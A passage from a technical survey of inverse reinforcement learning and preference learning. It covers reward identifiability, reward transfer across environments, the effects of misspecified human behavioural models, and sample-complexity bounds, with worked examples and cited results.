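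|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Shaping, redistribution, and how much worse the unchosen actions are | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations by a softmax expert | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always | No |

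Optimal demonstrations are not enough to determine the soft policy, because they do not show the size of each gap. They may also not be enough for a learner that cannot reach the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking of policies may be prudent.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. If raters always choose the better outcome, their choices show only how the outcomes rank. Suppose they always prefer outcome A to B and B to C, where B has a reward of 0. The learner must choose between B and a coin toss that gives A or C. If the rewards of A and C are 3 and −1, the coin toss is worth 1 on average, but if they are 1 and −3, it is worth −1. The comparisons fit both cases. Raters who make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts would choose B over C more often in the second case, so their choices would distinguish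 the two.

This advantage depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and having enough data to measure every choice probability precisely. The result for fragments also assumes that raters can compare a single step with no step, which is an unusual comparison to ask someone to make. Choices between lotteries over trajectories would reveal most of the same information without noise, since they leave only the reward's scale and shaping undetermined.

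So partial identifiability is often no problem for someone who wants a good policy in the same environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that many papers on reward learning ignore it because every feasible reward works as well as the true one in their applications.

### Using the reward in a new environment

If the example is changed so that going right also leads to L, the true reward still gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so left is better. The shaped reward gives 1.8 for going right, and later rewards no longer offset this because the agent never enters R. A learner with the shaped reward therefore goes right and has a regret of 1. A learner that copied the demonstrator would go left and have no regret.

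This is consistent with the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, because the theorem attaches the reward to the whole transition, including the next state. Moving right from S to L would then have a shaping term of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and left would still be better. The learner instead stored the 1.8 as a reward for the action "right", wherever the action leads. Cao and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent in a fixed environment, since one can average over the next state. They stop being equivalent when the dynamics change.

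Learning a reward for whole transitions does not solve the problem. In the original environment, nobody went right and arrived in L, so the demonstrations don't reveal the reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the old and new dynamics differ for some state and action, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new environment without changing its expected reward in the old one. If the dynamics differ in enough places, the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the new environment. The result covers any data computable from the Q function, including optimal and softmax demonstrations. Noisy comparisons of fragments are an exception as long as the new dynamics make no new transitions possible, because these comparisons determine the reward of every transition that was possible before.

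### Demonstrations from several environments

A second demonstrator can rule out the shaped reward. In the changed environment, a softmax person with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time under the true reward, but would do so only 31% of the time under the shaped reward. A second demonstrator in the original environment would also work if they had a different discount. With a discount of 0.5, the later steps in R reduce the return by only 0.2 in total, so the shaped reward makes right worth 1.6 and wrongly predicts that the person will usually go right.

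Cao and colleagues generalise this to two softmax experts who have the same reward and a known β, but different dynamics or discounts. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward with an unknown V. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree:

β log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)].

There is one such linear equation for every state and action, and two unknowns for every state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour in a task that never ends. The method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same wrong reward, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

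*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this into a test that anyone who knows the dynamics can run. With |S| states, the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2|S| − 1. In all 100 trials on random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35.

In the left-right example, the two environments give a rank of 4, one less than the required 5. The two experts together rule out the potential at R, but the learner could still add the same amount to the reward for both actions at S, because neither expert ever returns to S. This would do harm only in an environment where the agent can choose whether to return to S.

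Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. A bonus for every rainy day adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it does not affect behaviour. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless in any new environment where the agent still cannot influence the weather.

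Two experts can provide enough information for a third environment without identifying the reward. This weaker condition holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, demonstrations under four different wind patterns did not identify the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new pattern. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward, but the weaker condition held for a third environment with much larger random shocks to productivity.

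A stronger assumption about the reward can replace some of the data. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of output, capital and investment. Once the learner knew that only these three features mattered, it could identify the weights exactly from two experts. If the true reward had depended on something else, this assumption would have led to the wrong answer.

### When the environments are almost the same

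The rank test is pass-or-fail and assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can pass the test and still be nearly useless together for identifying the reward.

Their example has a good state, where the true reward is 1, and a bad state, where it is 0. In the first environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the second, they have a tiny effect in the bad state. Both experts therefore choose almost at random, and the reversed reward, which is the opposite of the true one, explains their behaviour almost perfectly. The rank test passes however small the effect is. In a third environment, one action leaves the good state and the other stays there. With β = 1, a soft policy for the reversed reward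 leaves 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the true reward.

They replace the test with an angle. Each environment has a set of shaping terms that experts in it cannot reveal, and the angle θ measures how far apart the two sets are, ignoring the constants that they always share. It is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If each expert's regularised regret under the learned reward is at most ε, then the regret in any new environment is at most

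C ε / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. The proof requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, and regularisation strong enough to give every action some probability.

C can be very large because, with the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor of exp(2R/(β(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. The bound is for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether it can be much smaller. In their gridworld experiments, two experts faced wind from different directions. When stronger winds made the environments more different, the learned reward worked better under a third wind, as the theory predicts.

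With data from one expert, regret is guaranteed to be small only in environments close to the original. The regret bound includes a term that grows with the difference in dynamics and does not shrink with more data.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If different environments reveal different things about the reward, a learner can save effort by choosing among them. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change the weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing environments. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is softmax-optimal with a known β.

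The learner first tries every available environment in turn until its estimate of θ is roughly right. It then calculates how sensitive the optimal policy in each environment is to errors in each direction of θ. It requests the next demonstration in the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to errors in the directions that earlier demonstrations determined poorly.

After the first phase, the bound on the largest regret across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. This bound depends on how many reward parameters the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. For taking the environments in turn, the same analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term for errors in directions that none of the available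 environments reveal, and more demonstrations from the same set do not reduce that term.

In a test with 100 mazes, the method without its first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert moves at random, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward. The full method caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase, which the proof requires, seems longer than necessary in practice.

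### Carrying estimation error into a new environment

The ambiguity can also be resolved by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that has demonstrations from a source environment and a record of transitions, without rewards, from a target environment. They assume that the learner knows the average reward of some reference choice in every state, such as giving a patient no treatment. This assumption picks one reward from the feasible set, but if it is wrong, the reward is wrong too. In the left-right example, a learner told that each step in R has a reward of −0.2 would again go right in the changed environment.

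The simplest approach is modular: it estimates the reward from the source environment, then plans in the target environment as if the estimate were exact. The coupled method instead solves the equations for both environments together, in a single minimax problem. Both methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with finite data the fitted function for the source does not quite satisfy its equations. The modular method passes this error directly into the target reward, whereas in the coupled method its first-order effect cancels. Errors in the estimated dynamics affect both methods.

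The guarantees assume that the expert is softmax-optimal, that the learner's function classes contain the true functions, and that the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target. For both methods, the bound on regret falls only with the inverse fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data from each environment. Hao and colleagues do not claim that coupling is better for every finite sample, because the joint problem is larger and adds its own estimation error.

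They compared the methods in a sepsis treatment simulator, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest β they tried, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the error that coupling removed had little effect on the choice of treatment.

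## What does a learner converge to when its model of the human is wrong?

The guarantees for transferring a reward assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices, but nobody has an accurate model of how people do this. If the behavioural model is wrong, a learner with unlimited data still converges to a definite answer, but that answer may not be θ*, and the policy it induces may be bad.

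### The closest fit

Suppose people's choices follow a distribution P that no parameter in the learner's model can reproduce. As in the well-specified case, the population objective is KL(P ‖ P_θ) plus a term that does not depend on θ. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the parameter whose predictions are closest to P in KL divergence, if that parameter is unique.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average KL divergence between the real and predicted probabilities of each choice, weighting each pair by how often raters compare it. If the model is wrong, the learned reward therefore depends on which pairs raters compared as well as on what they want. The paper also proves that the model is right whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are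 independent draws from two distributions. Producing the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence, so Bradley-Terry may be wrong for such data.

One experiment compared simulated raters who follow Bradley-Terry with simulated raters who do not, and was designed so that both groups had the same closest reward. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached that target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry raters, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others.

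*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that a Bayesian learner fitting a Bradley-Terry model becomes certain of the closest-fitting parameters as it sees more comparisons, even if the model is wrong.

### A vote that hides how much people care

Even a perfect fit can lead to a bad policy. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 10. If each person votes for the option they prefer, A wins 60% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model converges to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. But the average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If the true reward is the average benefit, a learner that gives everyone A has a regret of 3.4.

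The fitted model predicts the 60–40 split exactly, so the KL divergence is zero and no test of fit on these votes would reveal a problem. The mistake is in interpreting the split as Bradley-Terry does, to mean people in general slightly favour A and sometimes choose B anyway. Here each person always votes the same way, and four in ten care a great deal.

Collecting more votes makes the policy worse. If the learner gives everyone the option with more votes, its expected regret is 2.04 after one vote, 2.88 after 25 and 3.33 after 101. Choosing the option by coin toss would give an expected regret of 1.7. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the share who prefer A is about 98% sure that A is better after A wins 60 of 100 votes. If A wins 600 of 1,000, the Bayesian's probability that A is not better is less than one in a billion.

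A is the wrong choice only if the average is the right standard. Using the average assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would accept A.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In the vote, the hidden context is the group a person belongs to. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to omit the grant, which helps most users slightly but hurts the students who need it.

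They prove that a Bradley-Terry learner with unlimited data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that raters prefer it to another option. The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give any number to any option. With two options, the Borda count simply picks the majority's choice. With three, it can overrule the majority:

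| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bradley-Terry reward, with A set to 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A also has the highest average value. But everyone prefers B to C, and this unanimous win more than makes up for B's narrow loss to A, so the learner chooses B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when the majority preference on every pair matches the averages. They also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Here the majority could get A by pretending to prefer C to B.

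The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the learner ranks A first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar reversal when raters do not give each option their full attention. In its example, raters compare three options equally often, and the fitted reward ranks B above the option they would choose after careful thought.

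If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's value, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value, under a mild condition on the noise. In general, though, no method that uses only comparisons can recover the averages. Suppose the 60% gain 10 from A and the 40% lose 1. The votes are the same as before, but the average difference is now +5.6, so any rule that chooses correctly in one case must fail in the other. Ratings of how much each person gains or loses would distinguish the two cases, if people could give them accurately.

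Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which raters judged half the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a chatbot's safety training. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both.

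One proposed remedy is to estimate a distribution of values for each response instead of a single number. Choosing responses by a low quantile of this distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method would not reliably fix the 60–40 vote, because with only two options, one cannot tell from the votes which option people disagree about more strongly.

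### When a demonstrator puts things off

Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. In an essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner trained only to predict actions can easily draw the wrong conclusions about a person's values if it misjudges what the person could do, what they knew or what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

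In the main example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working has a reward of −1. If she finishes in time, she gets a reward R, less a small amount for each day of delay. A fully rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two behavioural models. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that the paper was not worth the work. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because noise was the only explanation the model allowed for the whole sequence. The second model allowed for hyperbolic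 discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about the paper.

The error can persist because a badly wrong reward may predict almost every action correctly. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the right goal but gets some details of the plan wrong may predict fewer actions correctly, in which case maximum likelihood would favour the wrong reward.

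Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not certain, that the details of how a person works would reveal the goal, since models that capture the underlying mechanism do not always predict better. They give the example of language modelling, where models that ignored the tree structure of grammar predicted text better than models that used it.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general way to study these problems with unlimited data. Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the one the demonstrator follows. Each turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is r*, the learner sees the policy g(r*) and finds a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r*). The model f is robust to g if r̂ is always close enough to r*.

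How much misspecification a learner tolerates depends heavily on how close r̂ must be to r*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first requires only that r̂ and r* have the same optimal policies. Under this standard, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator tolerates anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This includes a person who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. If r̂ must rank all policies correctly, the same learner tolerates only a wrong temperature. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no misspecification under either standard.

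Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace these all-or-nothing standards with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, scale each reward to the same size and measure how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs. Up to constant factors, it measures the worst regret that optimising one reward can cause under the other, as a share of the range of possible values.

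They then give an exact condition for robustness. If f identifies the ranking of policies when it is correct, it is robust to g within a distance ε when there is a function t that moves every reward by at most ε and satisfies

g(r) = f(t(r)) for every reward r,

and not otherwise. The demonstrator must therefore behave exactly as the assumed model would for a slightly different reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator of this sort, who is a little mistaken about the goal of the task. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own mistaken reward would, and more demonstrations do not remove the bias.

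A small difference in behaviour is not enough to satisfy the condition. With β = 1 and rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 for A, B and C, a softmax demonstrator chooses them 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of the time. Reversing the rewards reverses these percentages, so a behavioural error of less than one percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. Ruling out tiny rewards does not help, because a large shaping term can make a reward bigger without affecting behaviour. However, their distance does not account for the size of the stakes, and in this example always choosing C instead of A has a regret of only 0.02.

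Their result on discounts is more worrying. No error in the discount is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which quantifies the earlier finding that shaping can turn even a slight error in the discount into a large error in the reward. Their explanation uses an environment where the agent can go straight to a final state or take a detour through another state. Suppose going straight gives a reward of 0.5, the detour gives nothing, and the demonstrator's discount is 0.89. A learner that assumes 0.9 could infer that the first step of the detour gives 90 and the second gives −100. With the learner's discount, these cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so the inferred reward fits the demonstrations. With the demonstrator's discount, the same reward makes the detour worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1, which is better than going straight.

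A learner with the wrong discount still acts well if it keeps that discount and plans in the original environment. In each state it chooses the action that the demonstrator takes most often, which is the right action if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The learned reward causes harm when someone corrects the discount, reuses the reward in another environment, or reads it as a description of what the person wants.

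Skalse and Abate prove the same limit of 0.5 for any error in the dynamics. They illustrate it with a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for each of these three moves gives the step an average reward of 1. So does a reward of −1 for going straight and an average of 2 for the diagonals. On a grid that is not slippery, a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

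Both results are about the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the rewards a learner may consider could avoid these results, provided that the true reward is still allowed.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case of their own. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite dataset, they construct a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward. The squared error in the inferred parameter is still more than half the largest possible.

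The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. Under certain rewards, the demonstrator is far more likely to take exactly those actions, but hardly ever takes others very close to them. Hong and colleagues consider such behaviour unlikely in practice. The construction also depends on choosing the demonstrator after seeing the data, whereas Skalse and Abate's results hold with unlimited data.

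Their positive result makes two assumptions: a unique parameter fits the data best under the true model, and both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a fixed parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × E[KL(π_human ‖ π_model)],

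where both policies use the true reward and the average runs over the states that the person visits. As the model of the person improves, this bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the divergence.

If a person's discount differs from the learner's, the divergence is at most 2|A|R|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), where R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, R = 1 and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3. The divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the four at random is only 1.39, so the bound is of little use unless the discounts are much closer.

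Strong log-concavity also rules out partial identifiability. If two parameters gave the same action probabilities in some state, every action would be more likely at the parameter halfway between them, so the probabilities there would sum to more than 1. The assumption therefore excludes the shaping that produces Skalse and Abate's result on discounts. In the detour example, a learner that knew the detour earned nothing would recover the reward of 0.5 for going straight, even with the wrong discount.

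Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in practice, and that two parameters can be close yet give opposite rankings of policies. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not limit regret in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward. They also describe a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity.

Each of their experiments had only one unknown number. In three gridworlds, the unknown was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. They also collected demonstrations of that game from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the learner's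 behavioural model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and small modelling errors never caused large errors in the reward. This is good evidence for tasks where people already know nearly everything about the reward, but weaker evidence for a neural-network reward with millions of parameters.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

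Some behavioural errors fade with time. For example, a person new to a film service may try several genres before finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's actions but not the rewards. What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns.

The first assumption is only that the person's average regret per step goes to zero. In a one-state problem, the observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that the person's latest action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's regret. But the observer may never learn the rest of the reward. For example, someone who always chooses A has no regret whether A is the only good option or all the options are equally good.

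The observer can learn much more if the person follows the softmax rule with a known, fixed β and the person's reward estimates converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then learn from how often the person has taken each action, by working backwards through the softmax formula. If the person's total estimation error after T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T. The bound on the observer's error is larger when the person rarely takes some actions.

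In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose a demonstrator chooses at random for the first 100 decisions and then follows the softmax rule for the true rewards. An observer who assumes that every choice follows the softmax rule estimates the reward gap between A and B as 0.55 after 200 decisions and 0.99 after 10,000, when the true gap is 1. The estimate improves because the early decisions, which the observer models wrongly, make up a shrinking share of the data.

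Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer of a softmax learner can also match the learner's eventual policy with total error that grows only as √T. None of this would help with Alice if she put off every paper until the last day, because her behaviour would never approach either of their models.

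## How many demonstrations does inverse reinforcement learning need?

If the behavioural model is right, more demonstrations bring the learner closer to the right answer. How many it needs depends on what it is trying to learn. Some results in this field are stated in terms of the number of observations of where an action leads, rather than the number of demonstrations.

The table gives the main rates for an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, or with d known features. The learner must get its error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

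| Goal | What ε measures | Data counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every reward that could explain the expert | Largest error in the reward of any action | Observed transitions | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Test whether a given reward explains the expert | Error in the expert's regret under that reward | Exploratory episodes, in addition to demonstrations | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², or H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² with linear features |
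| Estimate rewards that are safe to plan with | Error in the value of the expert's policy | Expert trajectories | At most H³S²/ε² |
| Imitate the expert | KL divergence from the expert to the learner | Expert trajectories | d/ε |

### Finding every feasible reward

The most demanding goal is to estimate the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) lets the learner choose any state, action and step, then observe a next state and the expert's action at the chosen state and step. It measures error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

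They prove that for every algorithm that meets the accuracy requirement there is a problem on which it needs, on average, at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

observations. The proof assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all of this effort goes into learning the dynamics. Each factor has its own source:

- SA is the number of state-action pairs. Any of them might lead somewhere unexpected, so the learner has to try them all.
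- H²/ε² comes from the value of what follows an action, which can be as large as H. To get a reward right to within ε, the learner needs the transition probabilities to within about ε/H, and that takes about (H/ε)² observations.
- The third H appears because the dynamics may differ from step to step, which gives the learner H sets of dynamics to learn. If they stay the same, the bound has H² instead of H³.
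- log(1/δ) is the price of confidence. In the hard case behind this term, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that slightly favours the good state. The learner has to find that action.
- The S in the last bracket is the price of wanting every reward. In the second hard case, each action shifts the probabilities of about S next states slightly up or down, in one of roughly 2^S patterns. Some feasible reward is sensitive to each pattern, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution of next states. For a single reward it would need only one average over that distribution.

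A simple algorithm achieves the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. It observes every action once in every state at every step, computes how uncertain its estimates are, and repeats until the largest uncertainty is below ε. The gap between the two bounds can still be large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 29,000 observations, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 7.3 billion.

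An error of ε in every reward can cause a regret proportional to Hε. Using this result to get a regret of at most ε therefore requires replacing ε with ε/H, which multiplies the number of observations by another H². Metelli and colleagues leave open whether fewer observations would be enough if the only goal is low regret.

Knowing more about the reward can make the problem harder by this measure. Suppose the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state. The expert takes an action that leads to state "plus" with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to state "minus". The other action leads to each with equal probability. The expert's choice then implies that plus is at least as good as minus, but a learner that estimates the first probability as slightly below one half concludes the opposite. However small this error is, the true and estimated feasible sets are at least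 1 apart, with rewards between −1 and 1. If the reward can also depend on the action, a small error in the estimated dynamics always causes a small error in the feasible set, because the learner can adjust the rewards of the two actions separately.

Metelli and colleagues know of only one earlier lower bound, from Komanduru and Honorio in 2021, and it concerns the easier goal of picking the right reward from a finite list. For problems with two actions, state-only rewards and a minimum gap between the expert's action and the alternative, the learner needs at least on the order of S log S trajectories. The bound does not show how this number grows with the accuracy required, since a reward from a list is either right or wrong.

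### When there are too many states to visit

All of these numbers grow with S, so they are of little help for a task like driving, which has continuous states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to assume a linear environment, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The amount of data needed then depends on d rather than S.

*Reward Compatibility* proves that this remedy fails for the feasible set. The counterexample has one step, S states and two actions. The first action has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second always has a reward of 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in one state and the first everywhere else, only θ = 0 is feasible, because the two actions must be equally good. A learner that has not seen the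 expert act in every state cannot tell these cases apart, so it needs at least S observations, even though the reward depends on a single unknown number.

The difficulty arises because a reward is defined as either feasible or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose θ = 1 and the expert takes the worse action in one state out of a million. If all states are equally likely, the expert's regret under this reward is one millionth. The reward explains the expert's behavior very well for most purposes, but the feasible set excludes it.

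The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no definition with a measure of how incompatible a reward is with the expert, defined as the expert's regret under that reward. In its example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has an incompatibility of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the incompatibility to 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first better describes what the person likes.

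To estimate this quantity for a given reward, the learner needs the expert's value and the best value any policy could achieve under that reward. It estimates the expert's value by averaging the total reward of each demonstration. For one reward chosen in advance, with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2H² log(2/δ)/ε² demonstrations are enough. With 10 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 738 demonstrations, whatever the number of states. To estimate the best achievable value, the learner explores the environment beforehand, collecting data that lets it plan for any reward it may later receive. In a linear environment, the number of exploratory episodes grows with d and not with S.

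The learner then accepts the reward if its estimated incompatibility is below a threshold. If the estimates are within ε of the true values and the threshold is Δ + ε, the learner accepts every reward with an incompatibility of at most Δ and none above Δ + 2ε. The same approach works for imperfect experts if their regret under the true reward lies in a known range. A reward's incompatibility is then the distance between the expert's regret under that reward and the known range.

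This tests a proposed reward but doesn't help find a good one. A reward of zero everywhere passes perfectly. Swapping the rewards of the cake and the soup in the first account of the muffin-eater leaves the incompatibility at 0.01, but a greedy learner would then serve soup instead of cake. The demonstrations don't show whether soup or cake would be the worse mistake.

If the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot explore, it may also be unable to find out where some actions lead. Suppose that everyone in the data goes left, so the data don't show where going right leads. A reward of 1 for going left and 2 for reaching some third state is feasible if going right does not lead to that state, and infeasible if it does. Unlimited data of the same kind would not show which is true, but the learner could still use them to learn two sets, one contained in the feasible set and one containing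 it. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics that agree with the data, and the larger contains those that do so under at least one.

*Reward Compatibility* likewise uses robust versions of incompatibility for fixed datasets. For environments without linear structure, its bound on the data needed to learn the dynamics is of order H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε² d_min), where d_min describes how well the data cover the environment. If some state and action appear together in only one of every thousand episodes, the bound is at least a thousand times what it would be with d_min = 1. The paper leaves fixed datasets in linear environments to future work.

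### A reward that is safe to plan with

A learner that will optimise its estimated reward r̂ needs a different kind of accuracy. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give two conditions that together are enough. The first is that the best policy's value under r̂ differs from its value under the true reward by at most ε. The second, which they call monotonicity, is that r̂ never exceeds the true reward for any action in any state at any step.

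To see why this works, write V̂ for value under r̂, and let π̂ be a policy whose V̂ is within ε′ of the highest possible. Then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε + ε′ ≤ V(π̂) + ε + ε′.

The first inequality uses the accuracy of the estimate on π*, the second uses the fact that π̂ is nearly optimal for r̂, and the third uses monotonicity. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most ε + ε′. Their Proposition 3.3 is slightly more general, since it replaces π* with a policy within ε̄ of the best, which can add up to 2ε̄ to the regret.

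The last step fails without monotonicity. In the example with three responses and true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, suppose the learner estimates 1, 0 and 5. The estimate is right for the best policy, which always gives the first response, so ε = 0. But the greedy policy for the estimate always gives the third response and has a regret of 2. An estimate that was too low for the third response would cause no regret, because the greedy policy would still give the first.

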